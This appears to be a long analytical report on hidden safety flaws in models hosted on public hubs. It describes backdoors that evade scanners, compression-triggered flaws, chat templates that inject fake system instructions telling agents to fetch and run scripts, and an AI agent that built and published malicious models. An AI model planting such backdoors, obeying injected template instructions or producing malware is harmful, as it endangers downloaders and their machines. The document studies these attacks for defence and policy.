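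Fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples can make a model much easier to attack. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on them, attacks on the model succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The damaging examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions, which a filter that searches for dangerous text is unlikely to remove.

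Publishers can make their models harder to attack by changing the training data. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in a large training set by their effect on the weights, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Removing the riskiest fifth cut the success of one kind of attack by up to 22%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on maths, film-review sentiment and code, and attacks succeeded more often after each. The most effective remedy was to mix stored harmful requests, paired with the safe model's responses, into the new training data.

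Both remedies count towards the cost of care, c, in the economic model. Someone who fine-tunes a model for maths homework gets a better maths model without using either remedy. But the flaw is fairly easy to detect, because a tester can give the parent and the derivative the same harmful requests and count the refusals.

### Flaws that appear only after compression

Compression rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so many different full-size models become the same compressed model. If the allowed values are a tenth apart, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Someone who wants to plant a flaw can look for a full-size model that behaves well but rounds to one that doesn't. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on language models in 2024.

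Every test of the full-size model could then be accurate and still not reveal the flaw in the compressed copy. Whoever makes that copy unknowingly activates the flaw. If a downloader complains, the person who compressed the model looks guilty, while the original publisher can point to a clean test. *Open Technical Problems* notes more generally that when many parties handle a model, it is hard to establish who is accountable for harm.

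Testing the version of a model that people will run would catch cases where compression has accidentally damaged the model's refusals. Each compressed copy would need its own test, and publishers often release several.

### Scanning for backdoors

Searching the weights for a backdoor is harder. The largest effort so far was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities without running the model, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It did better but needed much more computation.

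TrojAI scored detectors by how often they ranked a backdoored model above a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In early rounds with image models, the best teams reached about 0.9. In a 2024 round with language models, two teams scored 1.00. One of their tools, BAIT, relies on the fact that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence.

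Despite the perfect score, the same report calls large language models a "security crisis". The models in that round all had fixed sentences as triggers and outputs, whereas real attackers can use a topic or a whole conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often fitted the quirks of one round and did worse elsewhere. Clean models also set off false alarms, because they learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look much like planted triggers. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody could be sure they had removed all of it.

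Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gets the model to repeat fragments of that data, looks for strings that might be triggers, and tests whether they change the model's behaviour in characteristic ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If a hub gave a badge to every model that passed, all the clean models and 12% of the backdoored ones would get it, giving the badge a discriminating power of 0.88. In the earlier example with B at 100, that makes care worthwhile at any cost below 88.

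That figure is for backdoors of the kind the scanner detects best. Microsoft warns that the scanner has more trouble when a backdoor's output varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

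Other results from November 2026 are mixed. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in the model Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight test prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next word always matched the original's. Comparing the weights with the original's exposed the change, but that requires knowing which original to use and trusting it. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without the original, correctly labelled four of five backdoored models, though these had been used to develop it. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so it cleared none of the clean ones.

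In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors by reading only the weights. The two models were very small by current standards, and an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it. Any public scanner is likely to have this problem, because a publisher can run it privately and keep adjusting a backdoored model until it passes. A badge that starts with a discriminating power of 0.88 may therefore not stay at that level.

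### Who knows, and what it costs to find out

| Flaw | Does the publisher know? | Can a tester find it? | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | Yes, unless they passed on someone else's file | Often, by listing the functions the file calls | Almost nothing, since the hub scans every upload |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | Yes, unless they passed on someone else's file | Yes, by reading it or comparing it with the original, unless the attacker disguised it well | Minutes |
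| Backdoor planted by the publisher | Yes | Sometimes, mainly if the trigger and output are fixed | Specialist tools and time on a graphics processor |
| Backdoor from poisoned data or a parent model | Usually not | Sometimes, as above | As above, or less with a trusted original to compare |
| Refusals weakened by fine-tuning | Usually not | Yes, by testing parent and derivative | Minutes for direct requests, far more for skilled attacks |
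| Flaw that appears only after compression | The original publisher does if they planted it, but the compressor doesn't | Weakened refusals yes, backdoors only sometimes | A separate test of each compressed copy |

Of these flaws, only backdoors that a publisher plants in the weights fit Akerlof's argument, which requires that the publisher know about the flaw and that a tester have difficulty finding it.

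### Why the experiments can't show how common flaws are

Researchers planted backdoors in about half of the 125 models in BAIT's main test and in 41 of the 54 models in the Microsoft results. These proportions therefore don't show how common backdoors are on model hubs, which only scans and audits of real uploads can measure.

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a hub scans 100,000 models with a tool that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored models and flag 999 clean ones, so more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean. Microsoft's test had no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would usually produce none in a test that small, and even one with a rate of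 20% would produce none about one time in 18.

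## Experiments on how people choose when quality is hidden

How much a downloader can infer from a safety badge or a scanner's warning depends on how common flawed models are. Erlei and colleagues tested how well people handle this in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems.

### A market with three, six or nine lemons

Each of the 330 participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten about whether a patch of skin was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

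Participants faced a pool of systems with three, six or nine lemons. Some saw only the systems' names. Others could also see an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. These lemons did well in tests but failed in use because of poor training data. Participants knew how often lemons got a high score. Nobody told them how many lemons there were, but those who saw the scores could work it out, since four low scores meant six lemons.

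After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct. The pool then changed, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it. A separate group of 30 people chose from a pool with nine lemons but saw both accuracy and data quality, which together revealed the one good system.

With six lemons, all four good systems have a high score, and so do two of the lemons. Someone who picks a high-scoring system at random therefore gets a good one four times out of six. More generally, if λ is the share of lemons, and a label appears on a share h of good systems and l of lemons, Bayes' rule gives

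P(good, given the label) = (1 − λ)h / [(1 − λ)h + λl].

Here h is 1 and l is one-third, so the label's discriminating power is 0.67 in all three markets. What people can infer from it is very different in each:

| Lemons in ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a labelled system is good | Random system answers correctly | Labelled system answers correctly | Extra coins per ten decisions with the label |
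|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (not significant) |

The gain with three lemons is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. The gain with nine is too small to distinguish from chance, but only a small gain should be expected. Switching from a random system to a labelled one adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, which is worth 3.4 coins. People in the nine-lemon market delegated about a third of their decisions, so they could expect roughly 11 extra coins per ten decisions. With 50 people in each group, the study could easily miss an effect of that size.

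The label changed which systems people chose but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. With six lemons, the label should have led people to delegate more often, because a random system does worse than a person working alone and a labelled one does better. With nine lemons, people should have stopped delegating altogether, because even a labelled system is right only 34% of the time.

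Participants also overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their guesses hardly improved over the 30 decisions.

In Erlei and colleagues' regression, the label seems to have made up for nearly two-thirds of what people lost when the number of lemons doubled, although the researchers say it made up for almost all of it. Without labels, going from three lemons to six cost people 39.1 coins per ten decisions. People with labels and six lemons still earned 14.2 coins less than people with no labels and three lemons.

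Full information helped much more, adding 91.4 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine lemons. People still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected by delegating everything. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but did not test them.

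### What an imperfect safety label can do

If most models of some kind are flawed, a label has to be very good before anyone should rely on it. In the market with nine lemons, 33% of lemons had the label, but delegating to a labelled system would have been worthwhile only if fewer than about 10% had it. If flaws are rare, a label adds little to what people can already assume. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a badge goes to a third of those models and to all the clean ones. The badge then raises the chance that a model is clean from 99.9% to 99.97%, a difference few downloaders would notice or care about.

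In one respect, the experiment made labels more informative than they would be on a hub. Every good system had a high score, so a low score proved that a system was a lemon. On a hub, many safe models would have no badge because nobody had tested them. Suppose six in ten models were lemons, and 20% of good models and about 6.7% of lemons had a badge. A model with the badge would have a 67% chance of being good. A model without it would still have a 36% chance, only slightly below the 40% for all models, so downloaders couldn't use a missing badge to rule a model out.

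Where low scores reliably identify lemons, a hub could remove the low-scoring models. Removing the four low-scoring systems from the pool with six lemons would leave four good systems and two bad ones, so users would have the same odds of choosing a good system as if they had used the label perfectly. They would not have to look up or understand a score. Like any minimum standard, this would not remove lemons that pass the test.

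Quality in this experiment meant accuracy, which people understand and want. Safety is harder to score, and some of its benefits go to people other than the downloader. Participants also knew exactly how often lemons earned a high score, but a hub can't give that figure for flaws it can't detect. The AI systems were simulated, with fixed quality and no owners, so no supplier could cheat on the test, improve a system or withdraw a good one. The experiment therefore can't test the prediction that careful publishers will cut their effort or leave.

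### A laboratory market with real sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, put 936 students into groups of four buyers and four sellers to play 16 rounds of a game that works like a visit to a garage.

Each buyer has either a minor or a major problem, with equal odds, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 points and fixes only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A repair that works is worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers post their prices first, and a buyer who accepts has to pay whatever the seller then charges. A seller can leave a major problem unfixed, do an expensive repair when a cheap one would work, or charge for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one. If they don't trade, the buyer and seller each get 1.6 points.

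The researchers tried every combination of four safeguards, which made 16 versions of the game. Under liability, the seller had to fix the problem. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the repair actually done. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they didn't learn about other buyers' experiences. Under competition, buyers chose among four sellers instead of being assigned one.

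| Safeguards | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Major problems left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | None, by rule |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | None, by rule |

Standard theory predicted that nobody would trade without safeguards, and that either liability or verifiability alone would achieve all the possible gains. In the experiment, buyers without safeguards traded nearly half the time, although they averaged 1.00 point a round and would have earned more by staying out. Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability had no effect.

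Competition and reputation together nearly doubled the amount of trade but did not improve quality. So popularity can mislead buyers even when they soon find out whether their problem is fixed.

Liability succeeded partly because the rules of the game made it impossible to leave a problem unfixed, so no buyer had to prove anything or sue anyone. The result shows how much people gain from guaranteed quality, but not how to guarantee it. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose where nobody can measure the outcome. Buyers also paid more for a repair with liability, an average of 7.77 points compared with 7.08 without, and publishers of free models can't pass on their costs this way.

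The finding that verifiability failed to help applies less well to model hubs. In theory, verifiability works through prices, because a seller who makes the same profit on either repair has no reason to do the wrong one. In the experiments, sellers set such prices only about 4% of the time. Free models have no prices, so this finding is little evidence of whether verifying a model's parentage or file format helps downloaders.

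With no safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round, even though honesty cost them money. This supports the earlier objection that some publishers take care without a reward, and suggests that a market without safeguards can settle at a mix of good and bad sellers instead of collapsing.

Reputation may have done so little because cheating was hard to spot. A buyer with a minor problem gets a working repair from honest and dishonest sellers alike, so in about half of all trades the buyer learns nothing about whether the seller would fix a major one. Dulleck and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the much larger effects of reputation in earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues, where buyers always detected cheating.

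### Certificates, proofs and warnings

In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. But in an experiment on investment advice, such a label had little effect on what people did.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group read nothing about checks on their AI adviser. Another read that TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections, had certified it. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. These three groups invested an average of €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Neither assurance raised trust, although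 people told about the proof felt that they understood the adviser better.

In the certificate experiment, the money was imaginary and each person saw only one adviser. In the market of AI systems, people could compare the accuracy scores of ten systems side by side, and they knew how the score related to their chance of earning money. These differences may explain why the score had a clear effect and the certificate did not. If so, a hub should put its safety labels in search results, where people compare models, instead of on each model's own page.

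Tausch and colleagues then told participants how the investment had done after five imaginary years. News of a gain or a loss changed people's trust much more than the certificate or the proof had.

Warnings may have even less effect once people are using a system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had instructions to take their side, and some people saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, by up to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right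 people felt.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a hidden safety flaw, because people often don't notice flattery while it is affecting them. The warning was accurate and always visible, and people believed it enough to trust the chatbot less, but it gave them little protection. Participants couldn't switch to another chatbot, though, and a warning might be more useful to someone still choosing a model.

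### When AI systems do the buying and selling

AI systems have also played the repair game. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) found that without liability, people were generally less willing to buy from an AI seller than from a human one. In another version, human sellers could let a language model make their decisions and could set its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who chose combined earnings won most of the customers, and the market worked very well even without liability. This improvement disappeared when buyers couldn't see the goal.

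The experimenters guaranteed that the goal shown was the real one. Model cards, where publishers could describe what they trained a model to do, come with no such guarantee, so the result is less encouraging for them than it looks.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. Over 16 rounds without liability, the AI buyers learned to trade once prices were low enough, but they largely ignored whether sellers had a reason to cheat. Sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff planned to leave nearly every major problem unfixed.

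Letting buyers recognise sellers had inconsistent effects. With self-interested sellers, it cut the total earnings of four buyers from 160 to 55, less than the 102 they could have earned by staying out. With sellers that had no stated goal, it raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. Newer models may be better at the game, but the study gives no reason to assume that software agents choosing models on people's behalf would spot a lemon. They might focus on whatever is easy to compare, as these buyers focused on price.

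### Flaws that never come to light

In all the experiments that measured buyers' earnings over many rounds, buyers got some information about quality. Buyers in the market of AI systems could spot lemons quickly, because a wrong answer was 8.5 times as likely to come from a lemon as from a good system. By contrast, if a backdoor made a model misbehave in one use out of 10,000, someone who tried the model 30 times would have a 99.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

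Bayes' rule still applies to labels even if no one discovers a model's flaw later. But without complaints from users, the hub has to test the label on models with known flaws to learn how many lemons receive it. Downloaders would probably also misjudge how common lemons are. Participants' guesses barely improved with 30 rounds of feedback, and downloaders would get none.

Anything that relies on customers reacting to bad experiences does not carry over to hidden safety flaws in models. In the repair game without liability, buyers traded again 57% of the time after a good repair and 32% after a bad one. If bad repairs had looked like good ones, dishonest sellers would not have lost this repeat business. An undiscovered backdoor could even improve a publisher's reputation, since each month without an incident looks like evidence that the model is safe. Liability would also be ineffective outside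 the laboratory if buyers didn't know they had a claim.

Some sellers' honesty is more likely to persist, because they gave up money they could have kept. It is unknown how many publishers would do the same if nobody could ever find out. A direct test would run the market of AI systems with real suppliers who pay for quality themselves and can leave the market, and buyers who never learn which answers were wrong.

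## What scans and tests of hosted models have found

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the widest search for malicious models so far. The scan, part of a security project called Malspark, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories (the folders of files behind each model's page) on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

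All five malicious models were in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five make up about one in 45,000.

### Where the five models hid their malware

Düzgün looked in the chat template and at the end of the file. The chat template is the small program that formats a conversation for the model, and Fogel and colleagues had hidden instructions there in their experiments. A GGUF file's header shows where the weights stop, and the programs that run models ignore anything after that point, so an attacker can append a whole Windows program without changing how the model behaves.

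Whoever ran an account called Mir2k used both places. On 22 and 24 November, they uploaded two models with clean templates and a program called "ollie" stored after the weights in each model file. Ollie steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and gives the attacker control of the computer, but loading the model doesn't start it. On 26 November, they changed both templates so that the models would begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell would extract ollie from the model file and run it.

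The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted people who let AI agents run commands on their computers. If a message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

Anyone who read the Mir2k templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. A safety badge given at upload can therefore be out of date within days, unless the hub rechecks the model after every change. A scan on a single day also misses models that the hub has already removed and models that attackers haven't yet made malicious. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release.

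Düzgün's method reads templates and looks for extra data but doesn't test how the model behaves, so it can't detect a backdoor in the weights. It also wasn't designed to find malicious Python code, which other attackers on the hub have used. The rate of one in 45,000 therefore covers only two techniques in one file format on one day.

The attackers advertised all five models as uncensored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of models without safeguards, counted 8,164 compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face. If that number was still roughly right in November, about one in 1,600 of them was malicious, nearly 30 times the rate for GGUF repositories in general. This estimate is rough because it rests on five models from two accounts. The case also shows that an uploader can be honest about one flaw in a model while hiding another. People who downloaded these models got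 the lack of refusals they wanted, along with malware they hadn't asked for.

### Fake models that run code

Some attackers upload repositories without a working model. A repository can include Python code that a model needs in order to run, and Hugging Face's software is meant to run that code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that attackers began exploiting this in September 2026 with fake versions of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's models. The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server, and some versions also let the attackers control the server remotely.

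The most popular fake, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, nearly 12 times the total for Düzgün's five models. The number of infected machines could be far lower, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. Pluto Security estimated that the attackers' main wallet had received only about $5,000. The download count did not show that thousands of people had tried qwen2-tiny and found it sound.

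Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked qwen2-tiny too, but a copy under another account was still available when Antipov's article came out on 31 October. Bans do little to stop attackers who can open new accounts for free, but checking publishers' identities might make that harder.

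AI agents may further reduce the effort such attacks take. On 24 November the security firm JFrog reported on an agent that had built and published malicious models by itself, under the direction of a person JFrog couldn't identify. As ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains, the agent uploaded a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys. It then tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later it uploaded a fake Mistral model with no weights, which drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

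These counts leave out other criminal uses of the hub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web apps) that attackers used to promote fake game cheats. People looking for a model wouldn't normally come across them.

### Comparing the scans

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran each model rather than searching its files for suspicious code. They recorded what it did to the computer, such as opening files or connecting to the internet. Of the 105,000 Hugging Face models they ran, all uploaded between late March and early May 2026, 41 were malicious. They found none among 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle, a data science site that also hosts models.

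| Scan | Models checked | What the researchers looked for | Malicious models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 226,310 GGUF repositories | Hidden instructions in templates and extra data after the weights | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face | Harmful actions when the model loads or runs | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| MalHug, an earlier scan that Ali and Case cite | More than 705,000 on Hugging Face | Suspicious code in model files and dataset scripts | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |

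The rates differ partly because the studies define "malicious" differently. Ali and Case class only a few of their 41 models as real-world malware. The rest were presumably demonstrations, such as the harmless attacks that security researchers upload to test scanners. Counting only the real malware gives a few models per 100,000, similar to the about two per 100,000 in Düzgün's scan.

Bad uploads can do harm even if they are rare, because a few can reach many people. The five GGUF models averaged 486 downloads each, more than most models on the hub get.

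### What Hugging Face's scanners miss

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners. The hub runs an antivirus program and scans pickle files, an older format that can run code. It also uses tools from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal. All of these scanners examine files without running them.

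Ali and Case tested several scanners on their 41 malicious models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its pickle checks, caught 56%. Protect AI's ModelScan caught 29%, Fickling caught 80%, and ModelAudit caught 93%. These percentages leave out any malicious models that Ali and Case's own method missed, so they don't show what share of all malicious models each tool would catch.

The hub's scanners can also be slow. One of the 41 was a fake Qwen2 model that let an attacker control the victim's computer. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the model stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times before researchers reported it. By then, every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or still had the file in its queue.

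Scanners that search for known dangerous functions have trouble detecting new attacks. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious*, found that hub scanners couldn't detect some attacks built from the ordinary functions of TensorFlow, a library for building models. A hub can't ban those functions, because legitimate models need them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a flaw in Keras, another such library, that became public in early 2025. Protect AI wrote new rules to detect it, but other scanners on the hub still missed it weeks later.

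Stricter rules also block harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that lets a model use only the functions it should need, blocked the malicious models in its tests but also 20% of the harmless ones. A hub that applied such a rule to every upload would frustrate many publishers who had done nothing wrong.

A hub could also catch attacks by running every model, which looks practical. Ali and Case's method takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, 100 machines could get through 3.27 million models in about five days, though slow models would add to that. But this method would probably miss the two Mir2k models, which do nothing harmful until a user pastes the command. Reading the templates is a better way to find those, so a hub would need both checks.

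Choosing a safe file format doesn't fully protect downloaders. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a bug in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. Code that an attacker hid in a model's configuration file would run even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three similar bugs in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library. One would run an attacker's code if the repository contained a file named None.py. Hugging Face fixed those three in a release on 1 May, almost three months before the firm that found them published its research.

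Hugging Face usually acts quickly when outsiders report a malicious model. By 28 November, the day after Düzgün's report, it had disabled all five models, which had been downloaded 2,807 times. A copy of one was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. In the attacks described here, though, Hugging Face relied on outside researchers to notice what its scanners had missed.

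### How much safety fine-tuned models lose

Malware is easier to count than changes in a model's behaviour, which researchers have to detect by questioning each model at length. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, questioned a few real derivatives from Hugging Face and compared each with its "instruct" model, the version the original developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

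Each model received prompts from 15 public tests. The safety score, out of 100, falls by one point for each extra 1% of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, averaged over five tests. A separate cyber misuse score covers help with cyberattacks. Eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety and 4.8 points lower on cyber misuse than the instruct model.

One of the eight isn't really a derivative of the instruct model. It is the original Llama-3.2-1B, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and it did worst on both scores. Without it, the average losses are about 3.1 points on safety and 0.6 on cyber misuse. The other seven varied a lot:

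| Model | What its publisher made it for | Points lost on safety | Points lost on cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content safety data | 14.2 | 29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 5.7 | −4.3 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 |
| Abliterated | Answering without refusals | 1.9 | −0.7 |
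| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step answers | −6.2 | −11.6 |

A negative number means the model became safer. Six of the seven models became less safe on the general score, but only three became more helpful for cyberattacks. Most of these losses are much smaller than those in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where fine-tuning on ordinary instructions removed most of a model's safety score.

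The models' descriptions were a poor guide to their safety. The model trained on content safety data lost the most points, while the one whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals lost less than two. This may be partly because Han and Takahashi gave every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which could have hidden some of the damage. Three AI judges marked the answers, and in one check all three agreed only about 22% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

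Four models based on Qwen3-1.7B scored an average of 0.7 points higher on safety than the original, but one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. All four refused more harmless requests than the original, with an average loss of 20.1 points on that score. A downloader might well notice this, since a model that refuses ordinary requests is annoying to use.

The sample can't show how common weakened refusals are on the hub. Han and Takahashi started with 2,688 small models derived from four popular ones, then chose mainly from those with detailed model cards. Publishers who write detailed cards may be more careful than most, but Han and Takahashi also deliberately included some models trained on harmful data or stripped of their refusals. These choices could bias the results in either direction, and only a random sample would show the true rate.

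Han and Takahashi's search suggests that publishers rarely mention safety. Of 521 model cards for derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, only 60 documented any safety aims or measures. For all four base models, the figure was 147 out of 1,298. These totals include only cards that contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety. If none of the other cards mentioned safety measures, the share among all 2,688 models was about 5%. Some of the 147 may have been describing the removal of refusals, since their list of safety notes includes cards that do so.

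The safety lost in fine-tuning may be easy to restore. Han and Takahashi measured how the Llama instruct model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and turned the difference into a small patch that publishers can add to models derived from it without more training. On average the patch raised the safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, though the models also refused slightly more harmless requests. Making the patch took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. They didn't test it against attackers who search for ways around it. If the patch proves reliable, taking care over safety would require very little effort from these publishers, and even a modest reward could be enough for them to use it.

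### Models with their refusals removed

Removing refusals on purpose is much more common than uploading malware. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is a tool that removes refusals.

Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of upload. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. That is roughly 0.4% of the repositories in Düzgün's scan. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models more than a year earlier, but it included older ones, such as GPT-J, that never had refusals to remove. It reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, though a few very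 popular models raise the average, and the tenth most downloaded had over 2.5 million.

The publishers of most of these models advertise the lack of refusals, so the models are not lemons, but they may still help people do harm. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model, produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed.

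Researchers find uncensored models largely by searching for words like "uncensored", so their counts probably miss models without such labels. Nobody knows how many unlabelled copies there are, and these are the ones that would deceive someone, like the school that picked one as a homework helper. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found Hugging Face's own "Not-For-All-Audience" warning on only 16.5% of the uncensored models.

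People can also use an uncensored model without choosing it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Someone who installs an app may never see the label on its model's page, however clear that label is.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. It's less clear whether this covers a model that will answer anything. In early October the hub removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up the same publisher's other uncensored models, as well as models that other publishers had advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Publishers could conclude that the description is what puts a model at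 risk of removal. If they upload the same model without words like "offensive" on its page, downloaders will know less than before.

### Which flaws are rare, common or uncounted

Scans so far have found between a few and about 40 malicious files per 100,000 models, depending on what researchers look for and whether they count demonstrations. Because malicious files are so rare, a hub would do better to remove them and keep scanning than to give badges to the rest.

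Weakened refusals are probably much more common. Most of the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had lost some safety, though usually not much. A label could be more useful here, because models differ and a downloader can't tell from their descriptions which ones are worse. Thousands of models have had their refusals deliberately removed, and as far as anyone can tell, nearly all of them are openly labelled as such.

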